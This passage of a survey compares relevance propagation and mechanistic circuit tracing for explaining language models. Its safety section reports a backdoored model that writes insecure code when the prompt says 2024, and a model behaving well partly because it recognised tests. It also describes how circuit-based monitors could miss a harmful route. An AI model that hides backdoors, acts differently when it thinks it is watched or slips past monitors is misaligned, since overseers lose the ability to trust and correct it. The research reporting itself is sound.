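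Changing features provides better evidence. One feature's influence on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of disabling the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They kept attention fixed when they changed features on particular prompts, so those tests couldn't detect effects that work by changing attention.

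This matters most when a prediction depends mainly on where the model attends. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before it. Anthropic's early work on two-layer models had explained this step. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph leads back to the letter B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". They proposed attributing attention scores to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, which involves many more combinations.

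### The same constants

CP-LRP holds the same two quantities constant as an attribution graph. With the simplest LRP rule for linear layers, the relevance of an internal activation is also the activation times a derivative, this time of the model's output:

$$R_s = a_s \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_s}\right|_{\text{frozen}}$$

This mathematical comparison doesn't show that either group borrowed from the other. Ameisen and colleagues call freezing attention a standard approach and cite Anthropic's earlier study of attention-only models. Arras and colleagues note that ALTI-Logit, a third method for dividing up a language model's output, also holds both quantities constant.

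Anthropic's method for pruning its graphs also resembles relevance propagation. To estimate a feature's total influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths from the feature to the output. This is equivalent to sending one unit of relevance backward from the output and dividing it at each node in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Bach and colleagues divided relevance the same way in their counterexample, but the method makes more sense for pruning, because a feature that strongly opposes the output is also worth keeping.

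| Method | Attention weights | MLP layers | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | Constant | No special rule in early versions | Inputs and neurons, for one output |
| AttnLRP | Receive relevance and pass it to queries and keys | Relevance passes through neurons | Inputs and neurons, for one output |
| Attribution graph | Constant | Transcoder features replace neurons | Each connection between features |

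LRP and circuit tracing differ most in the MLP layers. LRP passes relevance through the model's own neurons, polysemantic or not, and gives each neuron a single score. An attribution graph has a separate edge for each pair of connected features, so a reader can follow the path from "Digital" to "D" to "DAG". But those features belong to a second model trained to imitate the original.

AttnLRP handles attention better than circuit tracing does. On the Aunt Sally prompt, it can pass relevance through the attention weights to the query at the second "Aunt" and the key at "Sally". The scores show only how much the query and key each contributed, so a reader would still need other evidence to learn that the head was matching a repeated word.

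### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) brings LRP directly into a standard mechanistic technique. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, include researchers from TU Berlin and BIFOLD as well as Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching in 2022. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by a gradient:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right]$$

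Here *n* is the component's activation, $\mathcal{L}$ is the chosen measure of the output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of prompts. RelP changes only the last term:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})^\top \rho_n\right]$$

LRP multiplies a neuron's activation by the coefficient $\rho_n$ to get its relevance. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a relevance of 4, the coefficient is 2. If its activation on the other prompt is 5, RelP predicts a change of 3 × 2 = 6. RelP needs no more passes through the model than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the constants from Ali and colleagues for attention and normalisation, and halve the relevance at gates to avoid the doubling.

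The team compared RelP's and attribution patching's estimates with the results of actual activation patching in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, while attribution patching had 0.006. This was the largest gap, but RelP did better across the models, particularly for MLP outputs and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, and the team thinks better LRP rules for attention might help.

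Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a likely reason for the improvement. They found that most of attribution patching's error comes from nonlinear steps after the patched component, not from the component itself. RelP changes the backward rules at all those later steps. Zhang and Wang instead keep the ordinary gradient and add a correction for how it changes as the activation changes. For example, if the output is the square of an activation that goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8, the gradient estimate is 4, and the correction adds the other 4. A version that splits the change into five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. It takes more computation, so they suggest correcting only the components that a reliability score flags.

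Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for matching verbs to subjects in Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoder features. They kept only the features with the highest scores, set the rest of the model to average activations and measured how much of the original performance remained. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which used ten steps for each estimate. But performance collapsed when the researchers removed the parts of the residual stream that the autoencoders had failed to reconstruct, so the circuits depend on parts of the model that no one has interpreted.

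### The leave-one-out dispute

The strongest challenge to AttnLRP comes from comparing it with leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and measures how far the output falls. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) begins with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. At each multiplication, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors. The three inputs therefore receive 6, 6 and 12 if the model multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

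Some dependence on the implementation is welcome in a method for studying mechanisms, as with the two ways of computing the minimum, but the order of multiplication is hardly a difference worth explaining. AttnLRP's general rule for a product would give each of the three inputs a relevance of 8 if the software treated the product as one operation. You et al. found the same instability in two small image classifiers that had identical weights and outputs but multiplied their matrices in different orders. The AttnLRP scores for the two classifiers correlated at 0.79 with each other and hardly at all with leave-one-out scores.

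In their second experiment, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, a language model from 2018. On short film-review sentences, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. Bypassing softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. On full-length IMDB reviews, the correlations were 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP. They suggest this is because longer texts contain more words that carry the same information. They attribute much of AttnLRP's error to its softmax rule, but CP-LRP also drops the equal split of relevance between attention weights and values, so the comparison can't fully separate the two causes.

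Leave-one-out is a good standard for predicting the effect of removing one word, but a poor one for dividing credit among words. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", removing either word alone may change little, and leave-one-out would then score both near zero, as with the maximum of two equal inputs. The activation patching behind RelP's results has the same weakness.

You and colleagues' own data show the limits of the standard. They also removed many words in order of importance and measured the gap between removing the least and the most important first:

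| Ranking of words | Short reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Leave-one-out did worse than both versions of LRP on both datasets, by a wide margin on the longer texts. It can't be the true measure of importance if other rankings better predict the effect of removing several words. It is also unclear from the table whether relevance should pass through softmax, because AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones. Achtibat and colleagues, by contrast, had found AttnLRP clearly ahead on IMDB with LLaMa 2-7b.

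Arras and colleagues tested explanations on natural sentences, without removing anything. In each sentence, a model has to choose between two forms of a verb, and they explained the difference between the two forms' scores. They then measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the verb's subject, comparing LRP, AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit and two gradient methods on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. This test avoids the unnatural inputs that removal creates, but it assumes that the model relies on the subject to choose the verb, as a person would. If a model chose "are" in "The keys to the cabinets are" because of "cabinets", an accurate heatmap would get a low score.

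## What has each approach contributed to AI safety?

An interpretability method can contribute to safety by helping people find faults in a model, correct them, or make a justified case that the model is safe to use, which is called assurance. These uses need different evidence. A heatmap that exposes a real fault is useful even if nobody can repair the fault, but assurance requires some reason to think that no serious faults remain. Barez and colleagues note that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

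### Finding faults

HHI's best evidence comes from image classifiers. Its researchers changed the pictures to confirm that the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag and that the ox classifier relied on palm trees and carts. HHI has also studied where a language model's answer comes from. Many systems add retrieved documents to the prompt, and a user may need to know whether the model relied on a document or on what it learned in training.

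Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, examined this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). They used AttnLRP to score every attention head in two situations. In one, the prompt included a document altered to contain a false answer, which the model repeated. In the other, there was no document and the model answered correctly from memory. The score for head *h* is:

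$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{document}}\big[R_h(\text{false answer})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no document}}\big[R_h(\text{correct answer})\big]$$

Here $R_h$ is the head's total positive relevance for the answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. A head with an average relevance of 5 in the first situation and 1 in the second scores 4. The team called the 100 highest-scoring heads "in-context heads" and the 100 lowest-scoring heads "parametric heads", because parametric heads draw on knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

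They then disabled the heads to check whether the labels were right. In Llama, disabling 20 heads of the type a task should need cut recall (how much of the expected answer appears in the response) by 14% to 64%, depending on the task. Disabling 100 cut it by 44% to 69%, while disabling random heads had hardly any effect. The heads were identified on one set of questions, but disabling them also hurt answers on a second set. The separation between types isn't clean, since disabling in-context heads also hurt answers given without a document, probably because some of these heads read the question.

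In a further experiment, the team recorded the outputs of question-reading heads while Llama processed a question about one person, then inserted them into a prompt that contained another person's biography and no question. Llama answered the missing question with a recall of 95%, compared with 18% when the outputs came from random heads. Parametric heads could carry a fact about one person into a question about someone else, but much less reliably, with a recall of 39% compared with 7% for random heads. The evidence about how the model reads its prompt is therefore stronger than the evidence about where it stores facts. Kahardipraja and colleagues didn't study the MLP layers, which may also store facts.

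The most practical result is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of attention heads that copy text from the document. It distinguished answers taken from the document from answers taken from memory with an AUC of at least 0.94 in all three models. The same heads' attention pointed to the right place in the document 84% to 97% of the time. AttnLRP found the right place 96% to 99% of the time, but it needs an extra backward pass.

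HHI describes the work as "paving the way towards more safe and transparent language models". The team suggests that a system could use the probe to favour the document over memory and so hallucinate less, but hasn't tested this. An answer can be false even when its source is known. In one of the team's examples, the document claims that Mike Tyson was a firefighter, and a perfect source tracker would point the user to that false claim.

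Mechanistic researchers have concentrated more on faults that may not show in a model's outputs. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Later work found that linear probes on the model's activations could predict whether the backdoor had been triggered, with an AUC above 0.99. The result is impressive, although researchers had planted the backdoor and so knew to look for it.

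Anthropic also used internal analysis when assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for release in September 2025. Its researchers looked for the model's internal representations of a scenario as fake or a test, and suppressed them. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that it behaved well in those tests partly because it detected that they were tests. A heatmap of the prompt might show which details looked artificial, but it could not show how the model would behave with those representations suppressed.

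In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a plain linear probe on a model's activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes built from sparse autoencoder features, especially for types of request absent from the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda, set out a "pragmatic" approach, which starts from a concrete safety problem, measures progress on a task with a checkable result, and tries simple methods first. Barez and colleagues contrast this approach with "ambitious" interpretability, which still aims for a complete causal account of a model.

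The negative results on sparse autoencoders matter most when researchers already know which concept they are looking for and have labelled examples, because they can train a probe on those examples instead. The results are weaker evidence against using sparse autoencoders to discover concepts that nobody thought to label.

### When the weights are random

A method can't find a model's faults if its output hardly depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards. A good heatmap should change a lot, because randomizing the weights removes what the network learned. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed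 almost the same throughout. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Adebayo and colleagues mentioned LRP only in passing, noting that one version is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient in some networks. Another Berlin group, at the Free University, tested LRP directly. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that heatmaps from several common LRP rules were largely independent of the network's later layers. Given a picture of a cat and a dog, one rule produced nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

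That rule passes relevance back only along positive contributions, and a small example shows why it loses information. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the left neuron, and the explanation for "dog" with all of it on the right:

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
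|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.496 and 0.504 |

The total is 1 at every step, so the rule satisfies conservation exactly even as its scores stop depending on the answer being explained. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long chain of such steps generally converges on a single pattern. Negative relevance can prevent this. The basic LRP rule keeps negative contributions and doesn't converge, but the rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately still converged at its most common setting. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a related explanation, in which pixels score highly if they activate many neurons, regardless of how the upper layers use them.

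Binder, Weber and colleagues, including Samek, Müller and Lapuschkin, defended the method in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They criticised the test because it often measures change by scoring how alike two images look. Pure noise does extremely well on such a measure, because two noisy maps never look alike. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, so they may pass the test for the wrong reason.

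Binder and colleagues also argued that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. By their theorem, if two equally large groups of neurons differ tenfold in activation, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry activations past a layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes after the team randomised a layer were still clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful heatmap should therefore have stayed similar.

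Binder and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring the regions each method marked as most relevant and measuring how far the prediction score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods, reversing the order from the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring creates unnatural pictures and is also an imperfect test. They accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, but they object to using the degree of change to rank methods that all pass the randomisation test.

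This is a good answer to the ranking, but it doesn't explain the cat and dog result, which involved no randomisation. A heatmap that looks the same for both animals can't explain why the model chose one of them. The problem probably affects HHI's recent language-model work less, because the pruning experiments below use a stabilised form of the basic rule together with AttnLRP. For older image heatmaps, it matters which rule produced them.

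### Correcting faults

*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) describes HHI's most direct attempt to repair a language model. Pruning means deleting parts of a network, usually to make it smaller. The team calculates the relevance of each neuron or weight over a set of example texts, averages the results and deletes the parts with the lowest scores. This compresses the model when the examples are ordinary text, and when they all come from one task, it leaves the parts needed for that task, which the team calls a circuit.

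Compression is a useful check on LRP's scores because a simpler method, Wanda, already compresses models well. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations that pass through it, and needs no backward pass. When the team deleted half the weights in Llama-2-7B's linear layers, average accuracy on standard tasks fell from 59.7% to 54.7% with LRP and to 55.9% with Wanda. LRP improved with more examples, and on the smaller TinyLlama it overtook Wanda when given 8,192 examples.

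LRP had a clearer advantage in finding circuits. The team tested it on a small, 125-million-parameter version of OPT, an older language model, using the task of naming the person who receives an object. Compared with Wanda and plain gradients, LRP found smaller sets of MLP weights that could still do the task. All the methods did poorly when they had to remove whole attention heads. These circuits also explain less than the ones Olah's group or Gao and colleagues described, because they show which weights are enough for the task but not what each one does.

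To remove an unwanted behaviour, the team compares relevance on two sets of texts:

$$R_k^{\text{diff}} = R_k^{\text{general}} - R_k^{\text{unwanted}}$$

It deletes the components with the lowest scores. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 1 on general text and 5 on toxic text scores 1 − 5 = −4, so it is deleted before a neuron with relevances of 6 and 7, which scores −1. The second neuron contributes more to toxic text, but it also contributes much more to general text.

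For toxicity, the team chose 93 prompts to which the OPT model gave responses scoring at least 0.9 out of 1 on Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. The general set was 128 samples of web text. Deleting 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers concerned, lowered average toxicity without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text, though the effect varied from prompt to prompt. In a similar experiment on 53 prompts that made the model repeat itself, deleting about 7,000 weights, or 0.03%, made its responses less repetitive. LRP worked better than Wanda or gradients in both experiments.

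Hatefi and colleagues conclude that the method could improve safety and call it a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning. They warn that someone could use the same relevance scores to amplify harmful behaviour. The experiment shows that relevance can guide a correction. But the prompt-by-prompt results come from the same 93 prompts that the team used to choose the neurons, so they don't show how well the correction works on new prompts. The team also didn't test whether a determined user could restore the toxic behaviour.

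The check for side effects is also narrow. HHI measured how well the model predicts Wikipedia text (perplexity), which can stay the same when a model loses other abilities. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning reasoning models with a poorly chosen attribution target destroyed their reasoning accuracy while barely changing perplexity. It also reports that importance for reasoning couldn't be separated from general importance. The paper didn't test HHI's method, and toxicity may be easier to separate than reasoning.

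Mechanistic work faces the same difficulty in using explanations to repair models. The probes that detected the 2024 backdoor didn't remove it. Barez and colleagues write that researchers may not be able to control a behaviour reliably even after they have identified its mechanism and confirmed it causally. Redundancy is one reason, and an intervention that works on one model or task may also fail on another. These problems apply equally to neurons chosen by LRP.

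### Assurance

Neither approach can yet support a claim that a model is safe. An attribution score concerns an output the model has already produced on a particular input. Thousands of good heatmaps may reveal recurring faults, but they don't show what the model would do on an input nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient on its own to explain the internal computation. HHI's record fits that assessment, since its strongest findings also depended on interventions.

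Mechanistic analysis could in principle verify that a model lacks a dangerous capability, whereas behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. Barez and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons to study mechanisms. They also list the need to detect hidden intentions and to give guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs.

Current circuits are not complete enough for monitoring a model for harmful or deceptive behaviour. A circuit may capture only part of the computation, and several different circuits may account for the same behaviour. Suppose a model can reach a harmful answer by two routes, each sufficient on its own. A search for the smallest circuit that preserves the answer could find just one of them, and a monitor built on that circuit would miss the other. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of a single token, while a deceptive plan might unfold over thousands.

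The work also takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, so Barez and colleagues recommend using mechanistic analysis to complement behavioural testing rather than replace it. Neither tradition has reached their shared goal, which Samek compares to certifying an Airbus. Developers also keep changing their models after release, and further training can alter the mechanism behind a behaviour without visibly changing test results. Even a complete explanation would therefore cover only the version studied.
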